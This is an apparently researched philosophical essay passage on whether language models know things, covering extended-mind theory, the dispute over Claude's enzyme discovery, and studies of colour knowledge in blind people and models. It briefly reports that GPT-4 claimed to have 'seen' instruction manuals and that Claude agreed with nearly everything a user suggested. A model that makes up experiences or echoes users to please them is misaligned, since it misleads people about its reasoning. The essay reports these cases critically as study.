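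One objection to the starting point is that drivers say a satellite navigation system "told" them to turn left, or "thinks" they are still on the old road, yet few would infer that it wonders about anything. Cappelen and Dever can reply that such everyday descriptions soon stop fitting a navigation system but keep fitting a chatbot through long conversations on any subject. Similarly, they say that the impression of talking to someone soon disappears with ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist by turning the user's statements into questions, but persists with ChatGPT. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* objects that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a better performance may only make the illusion more convincing.

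The links between the steps are a bigger problem. They hold well enough for people, but they sometimes fail for models. One model, for example, defined a rhyme scheme correctly but couldn't apply it. If one capacity doesn't guarantee the next, an argument that moves from answering to knowing, and from knowing to having desires and other capacities, needs separate evidence for each step. Cappelen and Dever may be right that a model that answers a question knows the answer, even if they are wrong that it has desires.

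There is such evidence for the most important step here, which is using one piece of information to work out others. Nothing printed in an encyclopedia affects anything else in it. If a misprint on one page puts Berlin in France, the article on German history stays the same. A human assistant who believed Berlin was in France would give different answers about trains and embassies, because she uses her beliefs to work out other things. Models do some of this. When researchers altered Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, its next move changed to match, and ChatGPT adapted a technique for rectangles to a triangle. Models do this less reliably than people, as the reversal curse shows.

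### Could the knowledge belong to the person and the model together?

Andy Clark and David Chalmers introduced their notebook example in "The Extended Mind" (1998). Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs in a notebook, so he looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. Their conditions are that Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what it says without checking.

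If someone used a language model like this, then under the theory she would have the knowledge and the model, like the notebook, would not. The theory therefore supports the comparison with a reference book, but only for people who use a model this way. Most careful users don't meet the last condition, because they check a model's answers before relying on them.

Edwin Hutchins describes a different arrangement in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), based on his time with the navigation team of a US Navy ship. Near land, sailors on either side of the ship measure the direction of landmarks and report the figures by telephone. Another sailor writes them down, and another uses them to draw lines on a chart that cross at the ship's position. The team works out the position even though the sailors who take the measurements never see the chart and the one who draws the lines never sees the landmarks.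 No single person owns this process the way Otto owns his notebook.

A mathematician and a model may work like this, with each supplying steps that the other lacks. Researchers who study such pairs often ask whether they achieve "complementarity", which Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define by comparing errors. If $L$ measures how far predictions are from the truth, the pair achieves complementarity on a set of cases when

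$$L_{\text{pair}} < \min(L_{\text{human}},\, L_{\text{AI}})$$

For example, suppose a doctor alone misjudges 20 of 100 scans, a model alone misjudges 18, and the doctor misjudges 12 when she uses the model. The pair does better than either member. Ferrario and colleagues argue that a record of such results is evidence that the pair is a reliable process, which gives a patient a reason to believe its diagnosis. It is only one piece of evidence, because two very poor judges can do slightly better together than either does alone and still be poor.

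This explains when other people may rely on what the pair produces. It doesn't settle what the model knows, because a group can know something however much or little each member knows. A sailor who reads a bearing and the telephone that carries it both help to locate the ship, but the telephone knows nothing, while the sailor knows the bearing whether or not he knows where the ship is.

### Knowledge as the property of a community

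Some sociologists would say that even a model and the person directing it are too small a group to have knowledge on their own. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) regard knowledge as something that societies and groups achieve. Individuals share in it by growing up in a society and, in science, by apprenticing among experts. Much of what they learn is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down.

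One of their examples is an early type of laser. Scientists who built it from the published circuit diagram would naturally put a heavy component, about the size of a car battery, on the bench, and the laser didn't work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the component upside down above the laser, which happened to keep one wire short. The laser worked because that wire was short, but people could follow the habit without knowing this, and the explanation appeared in the literature only later.

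Physicists also learn which papers to ignore. Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard way of detecting the waves. It looked professional, and its author was a physics professor, but they all recognised it as fringe work and put it aside. They mentioned its style, the unfamiliar journal and an author they had never heard of. Collins and Thorne say that physicists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking to each other in small groups, which don't include language models.

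They conclude that the intelligence is in the people, not the models. They argue that when models seem to get cleverer, it is usually because people have written more about a problem or companies have corrected the models by hand. On this account, a model is more like a well-stocked library than a member of the research group.

The first half of the argument is persuasive about what models are likely to miss, and it fits the research agents that couldn't tell which criticisms of their papers were serious. The second half is harder to accept. GPT-5.4 Pro's proof that a program always works for even m can't have come from a growing literature on the subject, because there was none. If knowledge belongs to the community, an individual physicist has it only by taking part. A model takes part less fully than she does, but so do people who learn a science entirely from books, and they still know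 a good deal of it.

Collins and Thorne make one exception, for what they call "hypernormal" science, in which researchers agree so completely about methods that progress consists of solving many set puzzles. Collins and Thorne see no reason why machines shouldn't contribute to this kind of research, and they give molecular biology as an example.

### The enzyme that Claude found

A dispute in molecular biology shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model is acting as a colleague or a library. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The discovery concerned reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists also first noticed CRISPR, the bacterial defence system they later turned into a gene-editing tool,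 as an odd pattern of repeats in DNA.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents searched a database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme and selected 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a string of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were next to two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and one for an unknown protein. Anthropic says its staff only gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments. It named the system ART, and nobody yet knows what the system does.

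Anthropic's claim was narrower than the headlines suggested. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the wider system, with its repeats and its extra protein. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say in their preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, that the session records show Claude reading the DNA directly and noticing the unusual repeats. They trace this to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA.

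Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, questioned the claim. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched its work. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago, using data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its agents found on their own. He had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper about the enzymes to Claude. Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no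 access to them.

In October, Mestre gave more detail in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026). He says that the two groups found the same genes in the same viruses, and that extensions had given Claude access to his team's shared files and messages. His other objection to the word "autonomous" is that Anthropic had set Claude a narrow biological problem and experts had already prepared the data. But he accepts that he can't be certain whether Claude drew on his unpublished work, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that it did.

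The overlap is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because two groups that search the same data for unusual reverse transcriptases may well find the same genes. Hindustan Times reports that, according to Anthropic's chief executive, a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, so more than one group was already close to this kind of result. However, the session records show only what the agent did, and don't rule out an influence from training. A model trained on part of a draft might be more likely to pick out certain repeats without mentioning why.

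Assuming that Mestre's dates are right, the two accounts have different consequences:

| Question | If Claude noticed the repeats independently | If Mestre's work reached Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent know that the repeats were there? | Yes, if models can know things, since it had read the DNA | Yes, on the same condition |
| Who knew about the system first? | Mestre's group | Mestre's group |
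| Who discovered it? | Both, independently | Mestre's group |
| Does the case show that Claude can spot such things without a tip? | Yes, within the field Anthropic chose | No |

The first row is the same in both columns because being told something, or told where to look, is an ordinary way of coming to know it. Morris knows where the tower is. The dispute between Anthropic and Mestre is mainly about credit and ability, and researchers could settle the question of ability without finding out what happened to the drafts. They could hide an equally odd but invented pattern, one that new agents could not have learned about from any manuscript, in a copy of the database and see whether those agents notice it.

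Mestre's other objection, that the problem was narrow and the data were prepared, is a reason not to call the work autonomous, but not a reason to deny that the agent knew what it had found. A doctoral student who looks for unusual enzymes in a database her supervisor recommended also works within limits set by experts.

It is less clear who "Claude" is in this story. About 950 agents took part in the search, and one of them noticed the repeats. They all ran on the same trained network, which the search did not change. The other agents didn't know about the finding unless the scaffold passed it on. A new conversation with the same model would start without it, and people who read the agent's report would know more about ART than the model.

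### Scales of autonomy

Mathematicians face similar arguments about credit. In February 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a standard way to describe AI-assisted results in mathematics. Each result would get one grade for autonomy, from mainly human work through collaboration to essentially autonomous work by the AI system, and another for how new and important it is. They also proposed publishing a card with each result that records the main exchanges between the people and the system.

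Two grades are better than one, because a model may do something trivial entirely alone or make a small contribution to a major theorem. But a single grade for autonomy would hide a lot in the enzyme case, where the agents did the search, people did all the experiments, and the result depends on both. The card would be more useful here because it would show who contributed which part. Neither the grade nor the card would show whether an idea was in the model's training data, so a result could earn the highest grade for autonomy even if the idea came from someone's unpublished draft.

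These scales measure how much people contributed, so a low grade isn't evidence that the model lacks knowledge. If Knuth had explained a proof to Claude line by line, the result would count as mainly human, but Claude might have known the theorem by the end.

### Which differences between models and colleagues matter?

Even if a model uses its information the way a human assistant does, it differs from her in other ways. The table lists five differences people commonly mention and what each one is relevant to.

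| What a good assistant does | Encyclopedia | Language model | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses some goals of her own | Never | Rarely, in ordinary use | Credit and responsibility |
| Asks for missing information | Never | Sometimes | Knowledge |
| Refuses a request | Never | Sometimes | Knowledge or responsibility, depending on the reason |
| Learns from one job to the next | Only in a new edition | Only through stored notes or retraining | What she will know later |
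| Answers for her errors | The publisher does | The company or the user does | Responsibility |

Wartime codebreakers didn't choose which messages to decode, but they still knew what the messages said. So a model's lack of its own goals is not a reason to deny that it knows things. Judging which goals are worth pursuing, however, is itself a skill, and a model that does it badly lacks that skill even if nobody ever asks it to choose.

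Asking for missing information is better evidence of knowledge. Suppose someone asks how long a train takes to travel 300 kilometres but forgets to give its speed. An assistant who asks for the speed shows that she understands what the answer depends on. One who makes up a speed and answers without comment may still know how to divide, but she has missed that the question is incomplete. A model might also make up a speed because the company that built it may have trained it to answer straight away. A researcher could separate these two explanations by asking the model whether the problem contains all the information needed to solve it.

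When an assistant refuses to use a lemma because it is false, her refusal is evidence that she knows some mathematics. ChatGPT's refusal to make the slave boy's mistake was evidence of the same kind. But an assistant's refusal to falsify a result because doing so is wrong mainly shows something about her values, since someone without scruples may know just as much.

In everyday work, the most noticeable difference between a model and a colleague is probably that the colleague learns from one job to the next. A colleague who needed the same correction every morning would soon lose her job. But knowledge doesn't require this kind of learning. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events, yet he still knew many things from before the operation and could follow a conversation while it lasted. A model between retrainings is somewhat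 similar, in that what it learns in a conversation is temporary.

The comparison with a colleague is weakest on responsibility. A human assistant who invents data can explain herself, apologise or lose her job. Ferrario and colleagues assume that a doctor who uses a model remains accountable when its diagnosis is wrong. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people remain responsible for its objectives and use. The term does not settle what such a system knows, since young children know many things without being held accountable for them.

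Responsibility affects how people can learn from a model. Hardwig's physicists rely on each other partly because each has a reputation to lose and can give the others her word. If a model can't offer these assurances, its users need a different reason to believe it, such as a record of accurate answers to similar questions. People rely on thermometers for that reason, and on some colleagues too, including those whose honesty they have never thought about.

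## What do blind and deafblind people show about knowledge without the usual senses?

Defenders of language models also draw two arguments from comparing them with blind and deafblind people. The first is that people who have never seen know a great deal about what things look like, so a model that has never sensed anything may still know about the world that people describe. The second is that needing help doesn't rule out ability. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, needed someone to spell lectures into her hand, but nobody concludes that she couldn't follow them. A model that needs someone to describe a diagram might likewise be good at geometry.

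Only the argument about assistance directly addresses premise 1 of the sceptical argument, because a model could need constant help or none, whether or not it has a camera or other sensors. The argument about senses addresses a different doubt, that a model's words are meaningless because it has never encountered the things they describe.

### Locke's blind man and Mary

In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke describes a blind man who had tried hard to understand the names of colours and one day said he knew what scarlet was. When a friend asked him to explain, he said it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought no explanation could give him a better understanding of the colour. According to *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), Locke accepted that a blind person could learn to call marigolds "yellow",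 but thought she might take the word to refer to their texture.

In Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment, Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision from books and a black-and-white television. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that the physical facts leave something out, though he later changed his mind. David Lewis replied that Mary gains no new fact, only the ability to imagine, remember and recognise red. On both views, she already knew that tomatoes are red. If a model trained only on text is like Mary, it could know a great deal about colour without knowing what it is like to see it.

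However, such a model lacks more than Mary does. *Temperature, Color and the Brain* points out that many colour scientists count black, white and grey as colours, and that in good light Mary sees them with her cones, the same cells she will use to see red. Someone born blind has no such experience to build on.

Researchers can also test Locke's claim more easily than Jackson's. If a blind person thought yellow was a texture, she would reason badly about yellow things.

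### What people born blind know about appearance

Kim, Elli and Bedny tested 20 adults who had been blind from birth and 20 sighted adults, with another 35 sighted people online as a reference group. Participants received cards with animal names in print or braille. They sorted 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour, and ranked others by size and height. The similarity between the blind and sighted groups' sorting patterns was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

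Most of the disagreements about shape and texture concerned details. Both groups said that birds have feathers, but half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, while nearly all the sighted ones said that they have skin. Sight was misleading about sharks, which have scales too fine to see easily. Most blind participants said that sharks have scales, while most sighted participants said that they have skin.

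The blind participants agreed with the sighted participants most about shape and least about colour. If blind people could learn about colour only by remembering what others told them, as Locke assumed, they should know most about the features that sighted people find easiest to describe. But the sighted participants found colour easier to describe than shape. When they labelled their piles of cards, they described colours in a word or two, such as "white", but gave long and varied descriptions of shapes.

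Kim and colleagues infer that blind people mostly work out what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, but most blind people chose the giraffe. This strategy doesn't work well for colour, since different kinds of animal can be the same colour, as polar bears, swans and sheep are.

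Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) offered another explanation in a reply titled *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*. If people seldom mention that elephants are grey, a blind listener can't remember it, however much she learns from other descriptions. Kim and colleagues had considered whether people talk less about animals' colours, but knew of no evidence for it. They also couldn't fully exclude Locke's own explanation, that blind people can learn a new shape from a description because they already know other shapes by touch.

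A later study, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues' *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), examined whether blind people understand why things have the colours they do. According to Barratt's *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (2021), 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people named a common colour for each of 54 kinds of object. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to have the same colour, and thought this less likely for two books. They also made similar judgements about objects from an imaginary island, such as a green gem that the islanders used for power, and they could not have memorised those answers because the objects were invented.

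Some of the blind participants' mistakes also showed understanding. According to Neuroscience News' *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, all the sighted participants said that polar bears are white to blend in with the snow, while quite a few blind participants said that they are black to absorb heat. Polar bears aren't black, but dark surfaces do absorb more heat, and someone who thought "black" was the name of a texture would have had no reason to give that answer.

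*A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) reviews evidence that blind children use words such as "look", "see" and the names of colours appropriately from an early age, and that their grammar develops as fast as that of sighted children. Blind children know fewer words for things that people can see but not touch, such as flags and the moon.

These studies are strong evidence against Locke, because they show that people who have never seen colours can reason about them correctly in new cases. They don't count against Jackson, who would say that the participants still don't know what it is like to see yellow.

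### Colour and other sensory concepts in models

In the 1970s, the psychologist Marmor asked people which colours were most alike and drew "colour wheels" from their answers. The American Scholar reports that people blind since infancy swapped a few neighbouring colours, such as gold and yellow, but their wheels were otherwise very similar to those of sighted people. They said they had learned which colours were alike from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets.

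If conversation contains that much information about colours, text may too. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how close colour words were to each other inside models such as BERT with how similar the colours look to people. The match was significant, and closer for warm colours than for cool ones. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour names paired with numerical colour codes, and the model could then name some colours from new codes. The examples would have been of little use to a model that hadn't already learned how colours relate to each other.

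Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. Half of the objects, such as a fairy-tale book, had a reason to be colourful, and half, such as an instruction manual, did not. The people and the model all gave higher numbers to the objects that had a reason. Individual sighted people's answers correlated at 0.72 on average with those of other sighted people. For blind people the figure was 0.59, and GPT-4's answers correlated at about 0.5 with those of either group.

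The explanations differed more than the numerical estimates. A blind participant said that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. GPT-4 said of instruction manuals, "Most I've seen usually have a base color", although it had never seen one. Sighted participants often mentioned objects they owned or remembered, so GPT-4 may have been reproducing the way sighted people talk. Its explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it made its estimate.

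Models' answers about simple colour facts now match sighted people's answers more closely than blind people's do. The same version of GPT-4 gives brown as the colour of aardvarks and pink as the colour of axolotls. Hauptman and colleagues suggest that a model can rely on memory more than a person can because it was trained on so much text. They leave open whether GPT-4 also has any idea of *why* things have their colours. Locke's description of someone who has learned colour names without understanding them may therefore fit a text-only model better than a blind person. Invented objects, like those on the imaginary island, would test this better than aardvarks, because a model's training text can't have described them.

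Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. Some ratings had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant a word is, while others measured how strongly people associate a word with sight, smell or hand movements. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, according to Hong Kong Polytechnic University. The models' ratings were closest to people's on the non-sensory features, less close on the sensory ones, and furthest away on movement. Models that had learned from images came closer to people on the visual ratings.

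The size of such a gap depends partly on training. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* mentions a study in which further training on some of the human ratings considerably improved a model's ratings of other words. Ratings also measure knowledge only indirectly. Someone who underestimates how strongly people associate "pasta" with the mouth may still know that people eat it.

Other comparisons are more favourable to models. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* reports that models can predict people's judgements involving several senses from text alone. But it also reports that GPT-4 sorted the same colour codes differently when asked in Russian and in English, so some of its colour judgements depend on how speakers of each language talk about colour.

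Training on images doesn't necessarily improve a model's grasp of sensory words. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) tested whether models could tell contrasting sensory words apart, and found that those trained on images did no better than similar text-only models. BERT, a text-only model, had the best score, 72 per cent.

However, recent models do use images when identifying what is in them. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) compared models with sighted people on photographs of objects. When the photographs were blurred, seven of the models lost as much accuracy as the people did. The researchers then gave models sharp photographs and told them to answer as someone with very poor sight. Even when the sight described would leave people guessing, the models identified 84 to 98 per cent of the objects. Yet when asked how well such a person would do,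 three leading models predicted most or nearly all of the loss. They knew facts about poor sight but couldn't reproduce its effects from a description, rather as Mary knows about red without having seen it.

### The octopus and the pure thinker

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller think that no amount of text could give a model even the knowledge that a blind person has. In a 2020 paper, they imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

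The octopus can handle small talk. When A describes how to build a catapult for coconuts, it can reply that this is a great idea, as B has done in similar cases. Then a bear attacks A, and she asks what to do with her sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't work out a useful answer. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, and argue that a system trained only on the words can't learn it.

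Bender and Koller gave A's question about the bear to GPT-2, which answered with nonsense. Today's chatbots give sensible advice, which weakens the prediction that systems like the octopus will reveal their lack of understanding. However, people have written a lot about surviving bear attacks, while the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from. The chatbots' success also doesn't affect the claim about meaning, because on Bender and Koller's definition a perfect answer could still be meaningless to the system that produced it.

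The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad has long raised a related worry, the symbol grounding problem. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone will find each unknown word defined only by other unknown words. Harnad thinks some words must be connected to things through the senses before the others can get their meaning from definitions. *Language writ large* applies this to language models, which it says completely lack such a connection. In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, Trott sets out a version based on psychology. If people understand "kick" partly by re-creating the experience of kicking, and if nothing can understand language without re-creating such experiences, then a text-only model doesn't understand language.

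People born blind show that understanding doesn't require sight, but even deafblind people have touch, so neither group can show that a thinker needs no senses at all. In 1887, Anne Sullivan spelled "water" into one hand of her deafblind pupil, Helen Keller, while water from a pump ran over the other. Keller later described this as the moment when she understood that things have names. Harnad could cite her in support of his view, because she first connected a word to a sensation and then learned much of the rest from language.

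In "Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?", David Chalmers argues that thinking doesn't require senses. He considers a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything. It could presumably think about numbers or its own existence. If a pure thinker is possible, a lack of senses doesn't by itself prevent a language model from thinking.

Chalmers's conclusion doesn't show that any existing model thinks, and someone could accept that a pure thinker might do arithmetic while denying that it could have any idea of coconuts. Bender and Koller's example is mostly about coconuts, bears and sticks, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. It is still unclear how much a system can learn about such things from how people write about them. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* also treats the role of the senses in people's own concepts as unsettled,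 and concludes that a lack of grounding shouldn't disqualify models in advance.

### Keller, Saunderson and their assistants

Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox when he was about a year old. He relied on other people to read to him, and learned mathematics largely that way, but he did the mathematics himself, calculating with a board and pins that he could feel. In 1711 he became Lucasian Professor at Cambridge, a post that Isaac Newton had held. He lectured on optics, including Newton's theory of light and colour.

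People were less ready to believe that Keller's achievements were her own, because almost everything reached her through Sullivan. Her admission examinations for Radcliffe College in 1899 happened to be a good test of this. As Keller recounts in *The Story of My Life* (1903), the college didn't allow Sullivan to read the papers to her. A stranger who could communicate with her only in braille copied them out for her. She passed, so the answers can't have come from Sullivan, whereas facilitated communication failed tests of this kind.

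Keller also found out shortly before her algebra examination that the paper used an American braille notation for mathematical signs. She had learned a different notation and had to learn the new signs in a hurry. If she had failed because she couldn't tell a bracket from a root sign, the result would have been weak evidence that she didn't know algebra.

Earlier, when Keller was 11, a magazine printed her story "The Frost King", and readers noticed that it closely resembled a published story by Margaret Canby. Someone had apparently read Canby's story to Keller years before, but she did not remember it. She later wrote that she could not always tell her own thoughts from things she had read. The same suspicion arises when a language model produces an impressive passage that may be in its training data. The resemblance was a good reason to doubt that Keller had invented the story, but not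 to doubt that she knew things. The examination tested her knowledge better than the story could.

### How accounts of disability treat help

Theories of disability differ on why someone like Keller can't read a printed algebra exam. On a medical view, the cause is her blindness. On the social model, which disabled activists in Britain developed in the 1970s, the cause is largely the decision to provide the exam only in print. A braille copy would let her read the questions without teaching her any algebra.

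The World Health Organization's 2001 classification of disability records "capacity" and "performance" separately. Capacity is what a person can do in a standard environment, normally without assistance, and performance is what she does in her actual surroundings, with whatever devices and helpers she has. A blind student may have no capacity to read print but perform well in a course full of printed books if someone reads them aloud to her. The classification doesn't treat either measure as the real one. The distinction is close to the one between narrow and wide abilities, and recording both measures would be useful for language models too.

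Neither approach implies that a person still counts as having a skill no matter what the helper does. But someone who only reads aloud to a blind person does none of the mathematics, and neither does an interpreter who only translates questions for a model.

American activists for independent living, also in the 1970s, argued that independence means controlling one's life, including the help one receives, rather than doing everything alone. A person who tells an assistant which book to read aloud and when to stop exercises that control.

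*Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) reports a study in which ten people who were blind or had low vision explored three-dimensional computer models through descriptions that a sighted assistant read to them from a script. The researchers wanted to learn how an AI system could provide such descriptions. Such a system would describe the object, and the person would decide what to make.

When people direct a language model, the helper, rather than the one being helped, usually chooses the task and decides whether the result is good enough. The argument about assistance therefore works for help that only gives access, such as describing an image or converting a file into a format that the model can read. It doesn't cover hints and corrections, which Keller didn't receive during her examination. A sceptic can agree that using a reader didn't diminish Keller's skill and still deny that a model has an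 ability if it succeeds only after being told to "check the second step".

### Guiding a model through a diagram

A conversation on Harnad's blog, *LLMs Struggle With Images; Users Struggle With Prompts* (2025), includes both kinds of help. A person showed Anthropic's Claude a diagram and asked for the size of angle AED. In the diagram, triangle ABC has a 40° angle at A and a right angle at B. Side BC continues past C to a point D, and a point E lies on AC at the same distance from C as D.

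The solution takes four steps:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\angle ACB &= 180^\circ - 90^\circ - 40^\circ = 50^\circ \\
\angle ECD &= 180^\circ - 50^\circ = 130^\circ \\
\angle CED &= (180^\circ - 130^\circ)/2 = 25^\circ \\
\angle AED &= 180^\circ - 25^\circ = 155^\circ
\end{aligned}
$$

Claude first answered 50°, as if the diagram contained only triangle ABC. The person labelled the corners, asked how many triangles there were, and pointed out the marks showing that CE and CD are equal. Claude then calculated 25°, which is correct for the angle inside the smaller triangle. The person objected that the angle in question was outside both triangles, went through the layout again, and eventually got 155°.

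The table shows where the main pieces of the solution came from.

| Piece of the solution | Source |
|---|---|
| 40° at one corner and a right angle at another | Claude, from the image |
| There is a second triangle | Claude, after the person asked how many there were |
| D lies on the continuation of BC | The person |
| CE and CD are equal | The person |
| The angle is outside both triangles | The person |
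| All the calculations | Claude |

Describing the layout and the marks was like reading a printed problem to Saunderson. He would have needed that help too, and could then have solved the problem himself. But the objection to 25° was a correction from someone who knew the answer, and it left few other angles at E to choose from. So the conversation doesn't show whether Claude could have solved the problem with only a good description. Giving Claude the whole description in a new conversation, with no further comment, would test this.

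One conversation is weak evidence for the blog's conclusion that AI systems handle geometrical words without forming a coherent picture of the space, though the conclusion may be true. Claude blamed a lack of "spatial grounding", but only after the person had suggested this explanation, and it had agreed with nearly everything the person told it. The blog also calls Claude blind, but unlike Saunderson, it could get some information from the image. It read the 40° and the right-angle sign, though it did worse than a careful sighted reader would.

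### Where the comparison breaks down

A text-only model lacks much more than sight. A blind person can feel the shape of a cup and hear rain, and has learned what words mean by living among people who use them. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* shows how much this experience contributes to knowledge. When blind and sighted people had to represent words by silent gestures, the blind participants made fewer gestures for animals and for objects too large or distant to handle, but not for objects that people do handle. Both groups might represent a banana by pretending to peel it, for example. The knowledge behind that gesture comes from peeling bananas, which no text-only model has done.

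Such a model even lacks the usual experience of words. In *A Blind Spot for Large Language Models*, Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues point out that a reader sees the shapes of the letters and knows how they sound, while ChatGPT receives only numbers that stand for tokens. A blind reader of braille feels the shapes of the letters. When the researchers asked ChatGPT about signs in Sumerian cuneiform, its descriptions often plainly didn't match them.

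The comparison with text-only language models is closest for colour, which can't be perceived by touch or hearing. A blind person has to learn about colour mostly from language, as a model does, but she can connect what she hears to other things she has experienced, such as surfaces, sunlight and the heat of a dark car seat in summer. If she understands colour, that is evidence that language can convey a lot about it to someone who already knows the world in other ways. Studies of models have to establish whether language can do the same for a system with no other source of information. So far, they have shown more about which facts models have learned than about how well models understand them.

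Blind people also have aims of their own. Keller wanted to go to college, and she decided what to study. Her aims matter for the argument about assistance because they explain why she was in charge of her education even when she couldn't read the books alone. They are less relevant to whether she knew what was in the books.

Many current models also process images, and a few process sound, so they no longer resemble someone who has never seen. For these models, the question of whether text is enough for knowledge is less pressing. They still don't have a body, and most learn from pictures that people chose instead of by looking around, but it would be odd to say that a model that can recognise a banana in a photograph can't know what one looks like.

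### Objections to the comparison itself

Some people object to comparing machines with disabled people at all. Georgina Kleege, a blind writer and scholar, complained in a 2005 essay about a figure she calls the Hypothetical Blind Man, whom philosophers have used for centuries as a prop for their theories. He is always completely blind from birth and seems to do little except wonder about sight. Locke's man with the trumpet is a clear example. But most legally blind people have some vision, and many remember having had more.

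The person in the exchange about the diagram said it felt like describing geometry to a blind person. This comparison is unfair to blind people, whether or not it is fair to Claude, since Saunderson was blind and taught geometry at Cambridge. Bender has objected more generally that describing people as if they were language models dehumanises them. Disabled people have particular reason to worry about this, because others have often treated them as less than full persons.

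Defenders of the comparison can fairly reply that it works only because blind people obviously know things, and that it doesn't imply they resemble machines in any other way. But the comparison can still do harm if readers remember that someone likened blind people to chatbots and forget why.

Other examples make the same points without using anyone's disability. Physicists know a great deal about ultraviolet light, which nobody can see. People who have never left Europe know that kangaroos live in Australia. A judge who relies on an interpreter still applies her own knowledge of the law. These examples have the same limits as the comparison with blind people, since everyone in them has senses.

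## How should "knowing" be defined for a language model?

Philosophers wrote the standard definitions of knowledge with people in mind, so another approach is to design a definition that also suits machines. Fierro and colleagues surveyed philosophers and computer scientists on whether humans and non-humans need different definitions of knowledge. Computer scientists generally said yes, while philosophers were more divided.

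### What a definition has to do

A definition has to exclude lucky guesses. A program that warns against every combination of medicines it is asked about will be right about all the dangerous ones, but it doesn't know which ones they are. The definition also has to exclude answers that a helper supplied, as when a user writes "Those two are dangerous together, aren't they?" and the model agrees.

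People also need a way to test whether a system meets the definition, which nobody yet has for the one based on intellectual virtue. But a test score can be either evidence of knowledge or what knowledge consists in. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations and gets 83 per cent of a test right. The other uses a formula from Newtonian physics,

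$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\, g\, t^2$$

and gets 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air resistance. If understanding consists in scoring well, the first program understands falling objects better. If the score is only evidence of what is inside a program, the second may understand them better, because its formula captures how distance depends on time. It can also predict that an object will fall about 31 metres in two and a half seconds, whereas a table with entries only for whole seconds has no answer. Chen and colleagues are discussing understanding, but the same choice arises for knowledge.

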